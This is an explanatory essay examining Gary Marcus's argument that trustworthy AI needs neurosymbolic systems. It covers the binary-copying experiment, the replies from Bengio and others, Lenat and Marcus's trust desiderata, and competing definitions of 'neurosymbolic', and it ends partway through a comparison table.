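# Does trustworthy AI need symbols? The case for neurosymbolic systems and the replies

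## Symbols, variables and neural networks

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from data, with the explicit symbols and rules of logic and ordinary programming. Its best-known advocate is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. Marcus has argued since the 1990s that the common kinds of neural network generalise in the wrong way, and more recently that nobody should rely on an AI system that lacks machinery for handling symbols. Opponents reply that larger networks, structure that networks acquire in training, and access to ordinary software tools are enough. Much of the disagreement depends on what a few terms mean, and a small experiment with binary numbers that Marcus published in 1998 illustrates most of them.

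### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts using data, rather than on rules that someone wrote. In *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) works through cases small enough to check by hand. A network consists of nodes, each holding a number called its activation, and weighted connections between them. To find a node's activation, the program multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function.

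A simple neural network has two input nodes and one output node, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of the inputs is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. With both weights at 0.5, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the network computes logical AND. With both weights at 1.0, it computes OR. No pair of weights makes it compute "one or the other but not both". The network needs hidden nodes between input and output to compute that. One hidden node computes AND, another computes OR, and the output node subtracts the AND result from the OR result. A network with at least one hidden layer, in which activation flows only from input to output, is called a multilayer perceptron.

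A language model is a large neural network whose basic training task is to continue text. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeff Elman built a small forerunner, a network that read sentences one word at a time and had to predict the next word. Current language models do the same task on a much larger scale. The network takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and to reason in steps. No one has to write down facts about the world or rules of inference at any stage, and any that the model has are stored in its weights.

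### Symbols, rules and inference engines

A symbol is a discrete token with a fixed role in rules that act on its form, such as a variable name in a program or the predicate "duck" in a logical formula. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) names four ideas that underlie virtually all software: variables, instances, bindings and operations. In the equation y = x + 2, the letters are variables, or placeholders. A number such as 3 is an instance, and setting x to 3 binds the variable to that instance. Addition is an operation. The equation applies to every number, including those nobody has ever put into it.

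Logic works the same way. "All ducks can swim" becomes "for all x, if x is a duck, then x can swim", a rule that mentions no particular duck. An inference engine is a program that applies such rules to stored facts. Given this rule and the fact that Daffy is a duck, it binds x to Daffy and derives that Daffy can swim. It matches only the form of the symbols, so it would reach the same conclusion if a nonsense word replaced "duck" throughout. Inference engines, equation solvers, database query engines and proof checkers are all symbolic components. A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with such components, though researchers disagree about how closely the two must be combined.

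Marcus himself insists that the presence of symbols settles very little. A network with an output node that stands for the word "cat" already has a symbol in a minimal sense. Marcus (2003), in *Cognitive Architecture*, the opening chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, says that whether such a network has symbols is a matter of definitions. He focuses instead on what a system can do with its symbols, above all whether it can apply an operation to a variable whatever the variable's current value.

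### Copying binary numbers

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, tested this with one of the simplest possible operations, the identity function f(x) = x, which returns its input unchanged. The inputs were binary numbers, and the network was a multilayer perceptron with ten input, ten hidden and ten output nodes. When the training set contained all 1,024 ten-digit binary numbers, the network learned the function. Marcus then trained the network on even numbers only. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the training set never had a 1 in the last position. The network failed on odd numbers, returning a final 0 instead of a 1. Changing the number of hidden nodes, the number of layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference.

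The 2020 retelling shortens the numbers to four digits. The training pairs are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, each matched with itself, and typical results on new inputs look like this:

| New input | Correct copy | Typical network output |
|---|---|---|
| 1110 (even) | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0110 (even) | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 (odd) | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 (odd) | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 (odd) | 1111 | 1110 |

The arithmetic of training explains the pattern. In its simplest form, the rule for changing the weight on a connection from node i to output node o is

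Δw = η × (target for o − actual output of o) × activation of i

where η, the learning rate, is a small constant. Back-propagation, the standard method for networks with hidden layers, adds further terms but keeps the features that matter here. The last input node has activation 0 in every training example, so the change in its outgoing weights is always zero and they stay at their random starting values. The last output node has a target of 0 every time, so training pushes it towards 0 whatever the other digits are. Nor does success at the first three positions help with the fourth, because the formula for one output node contains no reference to the targets of the others. Marcus's term for this is training independence: each output node amounts to a separate learning problem. More hidden layers leave the final step, from hidden nodes to output nodes, just as it was.

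The network has made no mathematical mistake, since "copy even numbers and subtract 1 from odd ones" fits the training data as well as "copy everything". Marcus calls its answer a "perfectly reasonable induction". The objection is that people choose "copy everything", though the evidence for this task was only informal testing of adults. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, also describes an experiment with seven-month-old infants that gives firmer evidence that humans extend patterns to new material. The infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable sequences with one pattern, such as "ga na ga". They then heard sequences of entirely new syllables, and looked longer at the flashing lights beside the loudspeaker when the pattern had changed.

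A rule with a variable, such as f(x) = x, works for 1111. To compute f(1111), one substitutes 1111 for x and gets 1111, regardless of which values x has had before. A processor does the same thing in hardware when it copies one register to another. It copies each bit to the corresponding bit, and the circuit treats the last position like the first even if the last position has never held a 1.

But substitution only explains how f(x) = x extends to new numbers. It doesn't explain how a system could learn that rule from four examples, so someone had to supply it. Marcus concedes that variables and operations don't explain learning, which is his main reason for wanting hybrids rather than a return to purely symbolic programs.

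### How far the example reaches

The failure depends on the network's architecture. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, repeated the task with five-digit numbers and two very small networks. A fully connected network, in which each input has a separate weight to each output, copied 12% of the odd numbers correctly, averaged over 100 training runs. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, copied 100%. Convolutional designs were almost two decades old when Marcus posed the problem. They succeed at this task because the positions share weights, so what the network learns about the first four digits also applies to the fifth.

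In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) found four simpler fixes, one of which merely feeds the digit 0 to the network as the number 1 and the digit 1 as the number 0. They call that one a hack, and they do not think these easy fixes solve the problem, which they regard as endemic in machine learning. In their other, more practical example, a network judged whether one sentence contradicts another. It was right on about 86% of contradictory pairs, but on only 78% when they swapped the two sentences, although A contradicts B exactly when B contradicts A. A version with the symmetry built in scored 85% on the swapped pairs. As with the convolutional network, the remedy was structure that the designers built in. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) adds that how the inputs are encoded also matters. With a separate node for each item, the learner could not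 extend an identity rule to new items, while encodings that spread each item over several nodes allowed it to do so in part.

Marcus anticipated this sort of remedy in the 1998 paper, which considers a network that moves a window along the digits and copies them one at a time. Marcus grants that such a network solves the task, but argues that it implements the symbolic procedure "repeat for each bit: copy it" and so is no alternative to symbols. A defender of Marcus's view could say the same of convolution. Mitchell and Bowers instead say that the convolutional architecture respects a symmetry of the task. Both descriptions fit the same measurements, which is one reason such experiments have not ended the argument.

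Others doubted that the failure mattered. *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (Elman, 1998) argued that no learner should be expected to handle a feature absent from its experience. Cats that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes, for example, do not develop the neurons that respond to them. Elman thought the interesting case was a familiar word in an unfamiliar role. In a simulation, a network that had never been trained on "boy" as a direct object came to predict it as a possible object of "talk to", because "boy" had shared other contexts with "girl", "Sue" and "Bob". Marcus replied that this was generalisation within the range of the training data, and that it involved a different kind of function, in which a new input does not require a new output. His reply seems right, but it also narrows the original criticism considerably.

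All of these networks were tiny and each learned a single task, so the copying experiment does not settle what current language models do. Whether transformers, the architecture behind those models, learn to bind variables during training is an empirical question that *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) and *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) investigate directly.

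### Two traditions

The symbolic tradition in AI goes back to John McCarthy's proposal in the 1950s to give programs common sense by writing knowledge down in logic. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1971) kept an internal record of a set of stacked blocks and reasoned over it, and Doug Lenat devoted his career to encoding everyday knowledge by hand. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) identify three problems that held this work back: knowledge of almost any real domain is incomplete, few statements about it are true without exception, and images and sound are too large for purely logical methods. The neural tradition is older. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described how neuron-like units could compute functions such as AND and OR. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks without hidden layers cannot represent some functions, and in 1986, David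 Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams introduced back-propagation as a way to train networks with hidden layers.

Also in 1986, Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a network that formed English past tenses without any explicit rule such as "add -ed", and the debate turned to whether the mind needs rules at all. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that the usual arguments for networks are coherent only if networks are a way of implementing a symbolic architecture. Marcus, Steven Pinker and colleagues proposed that the mind forms the past tense with a rule for regular verbs and a network-like memory for irregular ones such as "sing" and "sang". Through the 1990s, Ron Sun and others advocated hybrid models more generally. Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) divided symbol manipulation into three independent hypotheses: the mind represents relations between variables, it builds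 structured representations out of smaller ones, and it distinguishes individuals from kinds. The book is about human cognition and criticizes the multilayer perceptron, and Marcus says he cannot rule out alternatives that nobody has yet proposed. The early hybrids never gained much support, and from about 2012 deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, came to dominate the field.

### Four meanings of "trustworthy"

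The term "trustworthy" entered the argument when it moved from minds to machines, and people use it for at least four properties. Reliability means giving correct results consistently, including on repeated tries, reworded inputs and unfamiliar cases. Explainability means that a person can find out why the system produced a given output. A guarantee is a proof, under stated assumptions, that the system meets a specification, which is a formal statement of what it must or must not do. Good values, the loosest of the four, concern whether the system's aims or results are acceptable to the people it affects.

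Even in the copying task, a measured success rate, a guarantee and good values are different things. The convolutional network's 100% is a measured success rate. There are only sixteen odd numbers of five binary digits, so anyone can test them all, and for a given trained network that amounts to a proof. Nobody can test every sentence a user might type, so a guarantee for a system that takes open-ended text has to come from something other than counting successes. A guarantee of accuracy also doesn't ensure good values, since a circuit that copies perfectly will copy a forged prescription as accurately as a genuine one.

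Marcus's case for symbols starts from reliability. Marcus writes that people should not trust an AI system if they cannot count on it to behave reliably, but adds in a footnote that reliability is not enough, because trustworthiness has many other prerequisites, including values and good engineering practice. Belle and Marcus likewise treat explainability, guarantees and performance on data unlike the training data as separate problems for neural networks. They expect neurosymbolic methods to help, but deny that these are a "magic solution for trustworthiness", partly because formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify. Evidence about one property cannot replace evidence about another. For example, a system may follow rules that anyone can read and still go wrong because its neural part has misclassified a goose as a duck.

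## The argument, premise by premise

Marcus has made the case for symbols in a book, a public debate and several papers since 2019, with different co-authors and slightly different wording each time. Drawn together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People can trust an AI system only if it is reliable, including in unfamiliar cases.
2. Reliability in unfamiliar cases requires rules over variables, explicit knowledge and a world model, which is an internal representation of things, their properties and how they change.
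3. Neural networks that learn from data alone do not dependably acquire these.
4. Symbolic components supply them.
5. Therefore, trustworthy AI needs symbolic components.

Strictly speaking, the conclusion does not follow, because under premise 4 symbolic components are one source of what reliability requires, but there could be others. Marcus supplied the missing claim in 2020 when he called symbol manipulation "the only machinery that we know of" that can handle abstract knowledge reliably, though he qualified this with "to date".

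### Reliability in unfamiliar cases

Marcus wrote the book *Rebooting AI* (2019) with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Their New York Times article from the same year, *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (Marcus and Davis, 2019), begins with AI failures. Tesla cars in Autopilot mode had crashed into stopped vehicles. Amazon's face recognition system compared the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos and found 28 matches, all false.

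Marcus worries less about how many errors AI systems make than about where those errors fall. He calls current systems "pointillistic", meaning that they succeed in many cases and fail in others that look much the same. One reading program correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in a certain Super Bowl. When testers added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, the program answered "Jeff Dean". A good score on ordinary cases therefore gives little assurance about unusual ones. In the Economist interview *Don’t trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, Marcus says that validation is the key and that machine learning has no sound tools for it. He describes the search for explainable AI as to some extent "a bandage" on that problem.

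This premise is plausible for general-purpose systems whose mistakes have serious consequences, but it doesn't apply to all software. People trust calculators and calendar apps, which have almost no understanding of the world, because they know what the programs are for. Even for general-purpose systems, Marcus and Davis allow an alternative, which is to keep today's methods and greatly restrict what the machines may do.

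### Rules, knowledge and world models

A children's story that Marcus and Davis analyse in *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?*, the fourth chapter of *Rebooting AI*, best illustrates premise 2. A boy named Almanzo finds a wallet and asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Mr. Thompson slaps his pocket. To understand why, a reader has to know that people keep wallets in pockets, can drop things without noticing, can feel a wallet through a pocket, and hurry to check when they suddenly doubt something important. None of this is in the text. In November 2018 Marcus and Davis gave the passage to a leading reading model, which answered two of their four simple questions correctly and named Mr. Thompson as the person who found the wallet.

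No one can store an answer for every possible story, so Marcus wants systems to combine general knowledge with a record of the situation at hand. The 2020 paper lays out four steps towards building such systems.

The first is a hybrid architecture, which joins learning from data to operations over variables. Marcus points out that successful hybrids already existed. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, used neural networks to evaluate positions and a symbolic tree search to look ahead. Neural networks alone played worse.

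The next premise is that trustworthy AI needs large-scale knowledge, much of it abstract and causal. For example, "If a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape" holds for bottles of any size or shape. Davis, Marcus and Noah Frazier-Logue wrote general axioms about objects, liquids and containers, hoping a robot could use them to work out where water leaves a kettle of an unfamiliar design. Marcus expects machines to learn most of their knowledge, but wants them to start with built-in frameworks for time, space and causality, because a learner that already knows something has fewer hypotheses to search.

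Reasoning, the third step, saves a system from having to memorise everything. A system that can apply the rule that all humans are mortal does not need to store separately that Plato, Aristotle and Euripides are mortal. The fourth step is what Marcus calls cognitive models, which are world models of particular situations that record who and what is present, with what properties, at what time. A person who hears that a shelf holds two books, and then that someone has added another, updates their model to three. Marcus's "strongest, most central claim" is that systems that do not reason over such models will "forever resemble GPT-2", a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

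Premise 2 can be read in two ways, however. The weaker reading is that a reliable system must keep track of things and apply general rules to them. That is hard to deny, but a neural network might conceivably do it using only its weights. The stronger reading is that the system must represent the rules and facts as explicit symbols. The conclusion then follows almost immediately, but the premise assumes most of what the argument is supposed to prove. The wallet story supports only the weaker reading, because it shows that a reader needs to know about pockets but not what form that knowledge must take.

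### What networks fail to learn

In 2020, Marcus's main evidence for premise 3 was a collection of GPT-2's mistakes. The model continued a passage about clothes left at the dry cleaner's by placing them "at my mom's house". Given a passage in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it put the number of frogs at seventeen. Marcus argues that the model gets the type of answer right, a place or a number, because it has learned which words tend to occur together, but gets the answer wrong because it keeps no record of individual things as they change. Meena, a Google chatbot trained on almost ten times as much text, named the same band as its favourite and its least favourite.

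Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), made a well-known case for the opposing view in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Marcus replies that Sutton's examples come from closed domains such as games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. Success could be fragile even in games. Kansky and colleagues found that moving the paddle in the video game Breakout up by a few pixels drastically reduced the performance of networks trained on the original version.

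By 2026 the list of complaints was longer. Belle and Marcus name six limitations of purely neural models, which they consider "perhaps fundamentally irreparable". Two directly concern reliability. Networks struggle with hierarchical reasoning and cannot effectively tell causes from correlations, and they perform worse, sometimes catastrophically, when conditions drift away from those in the training data. Networks also need large amounts of data and offer no easy way to add what experts already know. The other two limitations are poor explainability and a lack of guarantees. Since a network computes probabilities over possible outcomes, it may predict one that breaks a safety constraint. Belle and Marcus say that drift troubles almost every statistical model that learns a distribution from its training data, not only neural networks.

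### The debate with Bengio

On 23 December 2019, Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of deep learning, at the Mila institute in Montreal. Marcus recalled in Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020) that the question was whether big data and deep learning alone are enough to reach artificial general intelligence. The question was about intelligence rather than trust, but Marcus thinks the two require much the same machinery.

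Bengio had himself written that the methods of the time seemed weak at generalising beyond their training data. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reported that the two found common ground on hybrid systems but disagreed over terminology and history. One substantive disagreement was over how much to build in. Bengio accepted convolution, the weight-sharing design that also solves the copying task, because it takes only "three lines of code", but he was wary of adding much more. Marcus answered that more than 90% of the human genome is expressed in the development of the brain, and that there is no reason to build in so little when machines have gigabytes of memory.

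The two kept exchanging written replies until 1 January. The organiser, Montreal.AI, lists the replies on its event page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, and several are about what "deep learning" means. In one exchange, Bengio bet that variants of deep learning could perform the symbol-like computation that humans do, but on a very different substrate from classical AI's and with human limitations, such as only a few levels of recursion. If he is right, symbolic components are not the only way to get the computation that reliability requires.

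Marcus conceded that this was conceivable and proposed testing it by looking inside a successful network to see whether its parts correspond to variables, bindings and operations. He would count a perfect correspondence as a victory for both networks and symbols, and no correspondence as a defeat for symbols. This test is fair, but it changes the conclusion from "trustworthy AI needs symbolic components" to "trustworthy AI needs something in it that works like symbols". A network that had learned to bind variables by itself would meet that requirement.

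Symbolic components provide rules over variables, but someone or something still has to provide the knowledge and the world model. Marcus's main example is Cyc, the hand-built store of common-sense knowledge that Doug Lenat launched in 1984. It drew sophisticated inferences about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after engineers had translated the story into logic by hand. Marcus writes that inferring the right model from a text is "in no way yet automated". So as of 2020, premise 4 was partly a research proposal.

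### Sixteen requirements for trust

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, approach the matter from the other end, by listing sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. Their list is flat, but the items fall into five groups:

| Group | Capabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Deduction; induction; analogy; abduction (inference to the best explanation); revising conclusions when new facts arrive; weighing arguments for and against | Countries have borders and Andorra is a country, so Andorra has borders |
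| Expression | Quantifiers such as "every"; modal phrases such as "believes that"; contexts | All Swedes have the same king, but not the same mother |
| Knowledge of itself and others | Explanation; theory of mind (a model of what other people know and want); knowledge of its own knowledge | It does not present a wild guess as confidently as a well-supported answer |
| Conduct | Explicit ethics | Everyone it affects can inspect its current principles |
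| Practical capacity | Sufficient speed; sufficient language and physical abilities; broad and deep knowledge | In conversation, it responds in about a quarter of a second |

Lenat and Marcus add that planning and learning draw on combinations of the items on this list. They judge that the language models of 2023 struggled with most of the list, while Cyc had some engineering solution for every item but was worse than a chatbot at producing and understanding English. They therefore propose combining the two.

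Some of the requirements conflict with each other. A logic rich enough to express whatever people can say in English makes a general inference engine far too slow, so most symbolic systems use simpler logics, and Cyc relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. Speed is therefore a serious problem for symbolic systems, while language models are very fast.

The list also describes abilities, mostly without specifying what mechanism should produce them. Lenat and Marcus derive it largely from what people can do, and don't show that a system lacking, say, analogy must be unreliable. In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) add two items, detecting inconsistencies and reasoning about alternative worlds, and argue that an open-source logic reasoner called s(CASP) can meet all eighteen in place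 of Cyc. But their chatbot relies on a neural network for parts of the list. It uses a language model to turn English into logic and to suggest some of the analogies, for example that *Titanic* resembles a Batman film because the hero sacrifices himself for others.

### Necessary, best or merely helpful

The conclusion comes in at least three strengths, sometimes within the same paper.

| Strength | Source | Wording |
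|---|---|---|
| Symbols are necessary | Marcus | "we must have the machinery of symbol-manipulation in our toolkit" |
| Symbols are necessary | Lenat and Marcus | Any trustworthy general AI "will need to hybridize" |
| Symbols are probably necessary | Belle and Marcus | "likely necessary", but "not sufficient on its own" |
| Symbols are the best route | Belle and Marcus | "the most promising path" |
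| Symbols help | *Rebooting AI*, excerpted in The Economist | Machines with common sense are "far more likely to be reliable" |

The wording in *Rebooting AI* is about common sense and understanding, so it supports symbols only if these require symbols. Elsewhere, Belle and Marcus call neurosymbolic AI a "promising (and perhaps only)" approach, which combines the weaker claim that it is promising with the stronger suggestion that it may be the only approach.

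The three claims need very different evidence. Showing that symbols help requires comparing a system with and without them, as with AlphaGo. Showing that they are the best route requires comparing them with alternatives given the same money and effort. Necessity is harder still to show, because no number of successful hybrids can establish it, and a single trustworthy system without symbols would refute it. Belle and Marcus cite AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program that finds geometry proofs using a language model and a symbolic deduction engine. It is good evidence that a hybrid can work, but hardly any evidence that only a hybrid can.

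They argue directly for necessity by saying that reliable answers about the world require world models, "which neuro-symbolic approaches can provide". This doesn't show that only neurosymbolic approaches can provide them, which is the same gap as in premise 4. They also write that, unless one accepts that scaling is all you need, it is hard to envision any other approach that rigorously addresses correctness and the integration of knowledge. That leaves out Bengio's option, which is neither scaling alone nor a hybrid with a separate symbolic component.

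In one passage they go further and say that a logical solver "distinct from the LLM machinery is unavoidable" (an LLM is a large language model). Marcus's 2020 test doesn't require a distinct solver, because a network that had learned to manipulate symbols internally would pass without one.

### From "has not" to "cannot"

Much of the support for premise 3 is a record of past failures. Marcus wrote in 2020 that starting with a near-blank slate and massive data "simply hasn't panned out so far". In the same paper, he predicts that systems without explicit models will resemble GPT-2 forever, but failures up to 2020 can't establish that.

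Marcus knows that this kind of inference is weak, because he objects to it when others use it against symbols, and his objections defend neural networks equally well. When critics say that hybrids have not worked well in the past, he replies that researchers had given up on deep learning in the early 2000s, before new hardware and larger data sets revived it. He answers the claim that hybrids cannot scale by pointing out that nobody has proved it impossible.

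Marcus's best answer is that the case rests on an explanation of why networks fail, as well as on a record of their failures. In the copying experiment, the arithmetic of training explains the failure, whatever the size of the network. He similarly argues that GPT-2 has no representation of individual things and how they change. He adds that Google, Facebook and Microsoft had fully tested the data-driven approach with almost limitless resources.

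The argument from mechanism is stronger than the argument from the track record, but it applies only to networks that have the mechanism. It demonstrates a limit of the copying network, though a network that uses convolution avoids that limit. For language models, it is still a hypothesis about what their weights contain, which researchers can check. The record up to 2020 was a sound reason not to rely on the systems of that time and a fair reason to fund alternatives, but it could not establish what later networks would be unable to learn.

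### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Even if a trustworthy system needs rules, stored facts and a way to check its work, its reasoning core may not have to contain them. *Rebooting AI* itself describes how engineers get reliability from the way they arrange parts. In the excerpt in The Economist, Marcus and Davis mention elevators built to carry ten times the expected load, bicycles with two brakes, and the space shuttle, which had five identical computers and could fly on any one of them. If two brakes each fail independently on one ride in a thousand, both fail on one ride in a million. Similarly, ordinary software around a language model could store the facts, do the arithmetic and block forbidden actions.

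Marcus rejects this for networks like GPT-2, arguing that nobody can build something robust from such unreliable components. The bicycle example contradicts this as a general principle. His point is stronger when applied to the connection between network and solver, because a solver gives the right answer only if the network passes it the right problem. According to Belle and Marcus, tests of ChatGPT with external tools in 2023 gave mixed results, because the model often lacked the common sense to turn a word problem into a calculation and did not reliably understand how to use the tools.

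That is a serious difficulty, but it also affects the advocates' own designs. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question into Cyc's logical language. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain day. The translation looked almost right at first glance, but it said that the date, rather than "you", had touched the object. An inference engine given that translation would have answered the wrong question, even if its reasoning had been perfect.

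Redundancy does give the advocates one good argument. Two copies of the same network tend to make the same mistakes, so the calculation for the brakes does not apply to them. A logic engine makes different mistakes, so Lenat and Marcus suggest using each kind of system to check the other. They say we should be suspicious when a language model asserts something that no logical argument supports, and equally when a logic engine deduces something with few or no parallels in human writing. This is a reason to expect symbols to help, but it doesn't require them to be at the centre of the system or rule out other kinds of independent check.

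### Trust in people

Trust doesn't require explicit, checkable reasoning, since people trust doctors and pilots without being able to inspect the rules they reason by. Marcus says the brain seems to work quite well "but we have no idea why". Human reasoning also suffers from confirmation bias, motivated reasoning and other well-known faults.

One answer is that machines should meet a higher standard than people. Lenat and Marcus admit that people don't usually demand full explanations from each other, with a source for every fact, but say that they do expect them in science and in important decisions about health or money. They also point out that language models make mistakes no person would make. ChatGPT told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies in it. People can allow for a colleague's errors because they can roughly predict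 them. These are good reasons to demand more testing and better explanations from machines, but they don't strengthen premise 2.

Explicit reasoning does not always bring certainty either. Most of Cyc's rules, such as "people love their children", are true only by default, so its conclusions are strong arguments rather than proofs. Lenat and Marcus warn that long chains of such steps can go wrong. If each of twenty steps held 95% of the time, independently of the rest, all twenty would hold only about 36% of the time.

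Marcus's other answer is that people do satisfy premise 2. Infants extend patterns to new syllables, and a child who learns the word "sister" can apply it to any number of families. He takes this as evidence that brains perform operations over variables, whether or not anyone can inspect them. If so, people support the premise in its weaker sense, that reliable thinkers need something that works like variables. But Marcus also calls the brain "an impressive neural network", one that evolution gave a good deal of initial structure. The brain is therefore not an example of a network that learned everything from data or of one that needed a separate logic engine.

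## What counts as neurosymbolic, and whether the claim can be tested

To test whether trustworthy AI needs a neurosymbolic system, we must first decide which systems are neurosymbolic, and the field has no agreed definition. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 172 papers from 2017 to 2024 and complained that researchers often misapply the term to methods said to reason but lacking a structured symbolic framework. They count only neural networks combined with components such as solvers or logical rules. Other definitions are much broader, and under the broadest, the claim that trustworthy AI must be neurosymbolic is almost empty.

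### Kautz's six types

The most cited classification comes from a 2020 lecture by the computer scientist Henry Kautz. It sorts systems roughly by how closely their neural and symbolic parts are integrated.

| Type | How neural and symbolic parts combine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Symbolic Neuro symbolic | A network takes in symbols, such as words, and puts out symbols | Ordinary deep learning for text |
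| 2. Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo |
| 3. Neuro\|Symbolic | A network and a symbolic program work side by side | NS-VQA, which turns a picture and a question into symbols and then runs a program on them |
| 4. Neuro:Symbolic → Neuro | Symbolic rules shape the training of a network | A network trained on equations and their solutions |
| 5. Neuro_Symbolic | The designers build rules into a network's weights or training objective | Logic Tensor Networks |
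| 6. Neuro[Symbolic] | Full integration, with symbolic reasoning inside a network | None when Kautz wrote |

Every language model belongs to the first type on the list, because its input and output are text. If that were enough to make a system neurosymbolic, GPT-2 would qualify and there would be nothing to dispute.

Other researchers use a stricter definition. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) separates systems that are merely hybrid from neurosymbolic ones, in which the network and symbolic knowledge form a single architecture. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe thirteen ways to couple a language model with rules. In all thirteen, rules decide which statements count, which step comes next and when a task is complete. A model that chooses its own next step and only calls a calculator along the way would not qualify. *Neurosymbolic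 Human-AI Collaboration* (November 2026) noted that there was still no universally accepted taxonomy.

### A definition with a formula

De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, offer something much more exact. They adopt a strict reading of the term, on which neurosymbolic AI combines neural learning with logical reasoning "in a principled way". A neurosymbolic model, on their account, consists of a logical language, a rule for evaluating its sentences, and a belief function, which usually comes from a neural network. To use the model is to compute

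F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

Here φ is a sentence and ω is an interpretation, one way of assigning values to all the symbols. The logic function l selects interpretations, usually those that make the sentence true, and the belief function b gives each interpretation a weight. The integral sums the product of l and b over all interpretations, using m to measure the size of a set of interpretations. When there are finitely many interpretations, the integral is an ordinary sum.

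The running example is the sentence "if someone is happy, they have coffee or a publication". A network takes a camera image from a mathematics department and estimates how likely each of the three conditions is. Suppose its estimates are 0.8 for happy, 0.5 for coffee and 0.1 for a publication, and that the three are independent. Of the eight possible combinations, only being happy with neither coffee nor a publication makes the sentence false. That combination has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the sentence is true with probability 0.64.

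The same formula also covers fuzzy logic, in which truth comes in degrees. One common version evaluates the sentence as min(1, 1 − 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1), which is 0.8. This differs from the earlier result because 0.64 is the chance that a statement with a definite truth value is true, while 0.8 is the degree to which a vague statement is true. De Smet and De Raedt fit 26 existing systems into this scheme, including DeepProbLog, a logic programming language in which neural networks supply the probabilities of some of the facts.

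The definition is strict about form but still admits systems that hardly combine neural and symbolic methods. De Smet and De Raedt point out that the belief function need not involve a neural network, in which case the formula describes an older field that joins logic with probability. An ordinary image classifier also fits the formula. If the language contains only the sentence "this is a cat", the calculation returns the network's own estimate for "cat". De Smet and De Raedt also admit systems whose rules of evaluation are neural, and concede that this opens a debate about what makes a system really symbolic.

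### Four spectra instead of a boundary

A third approach gives up on a yes-or-no answer. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, place systems on four spectra:

- **Reasoning** runs from implicit pattern-matching in a network to formal inference.
- **Assurances** run from networks trained without any stated requirements to networks that satisfy their requirements by design.
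- **Interfacing** concerns how people and the system exchange knowledge, and runs from a network's internal numbers to formal symbols with unambiguous meanings.
- **Learning** runs from no learning at all, through learning from data alone and learning guided by knowledge, to systems that revise their own knowledge.

The assurance spectrum is the most useful one for questions about trust, because a system can reason with explicit symbols and still offer no guarantee about its overall behaviour. The word "neurosymbolic" tends to blur this distinction. Chiatti and colleagues find such systems in industrial software, where ordinary "glue code" surrounds neural networks. They call these products "implicitly neurosymbolic" and rate assurances as their weakest aspect.

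Chiatti and colleagues also say that the symbolic component can be any computer program. This is much broader than the strict reading, even though the phrase "in a principled way" comes from Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luis Lamb, two of the RAIL paper's seventeen authors. The broad definition lets engineers compare very different designs, but it cannot support the claim that trustworthy AI must be neurosymbolic, because nearly every AI product on the market contains a neural network and some ordinary code. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment is only qualitative and still needs operational criteria and metrics.

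### Six systems under four definitions

Marcus's usage implies a fourth definition. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) classifies GPT-2 as a pure language model and a model that calls a Python interpreter as neurosymbolic "by definition". The table applies all four definitions to the same six systems. Kautz's types predate coding agents, and De Smet and De Raedt discuss only the last of the six systems, so the other entries in their columns follow from the wording of the definitions.

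| System | Kautz | De Smet and De Raedt | Chiatti and colleagues | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare language model | Type 1 | No | Implicit reasoning | No |
| Language model that reasons in written steps | Type 1 | No | Informal, still implicit | Partly |
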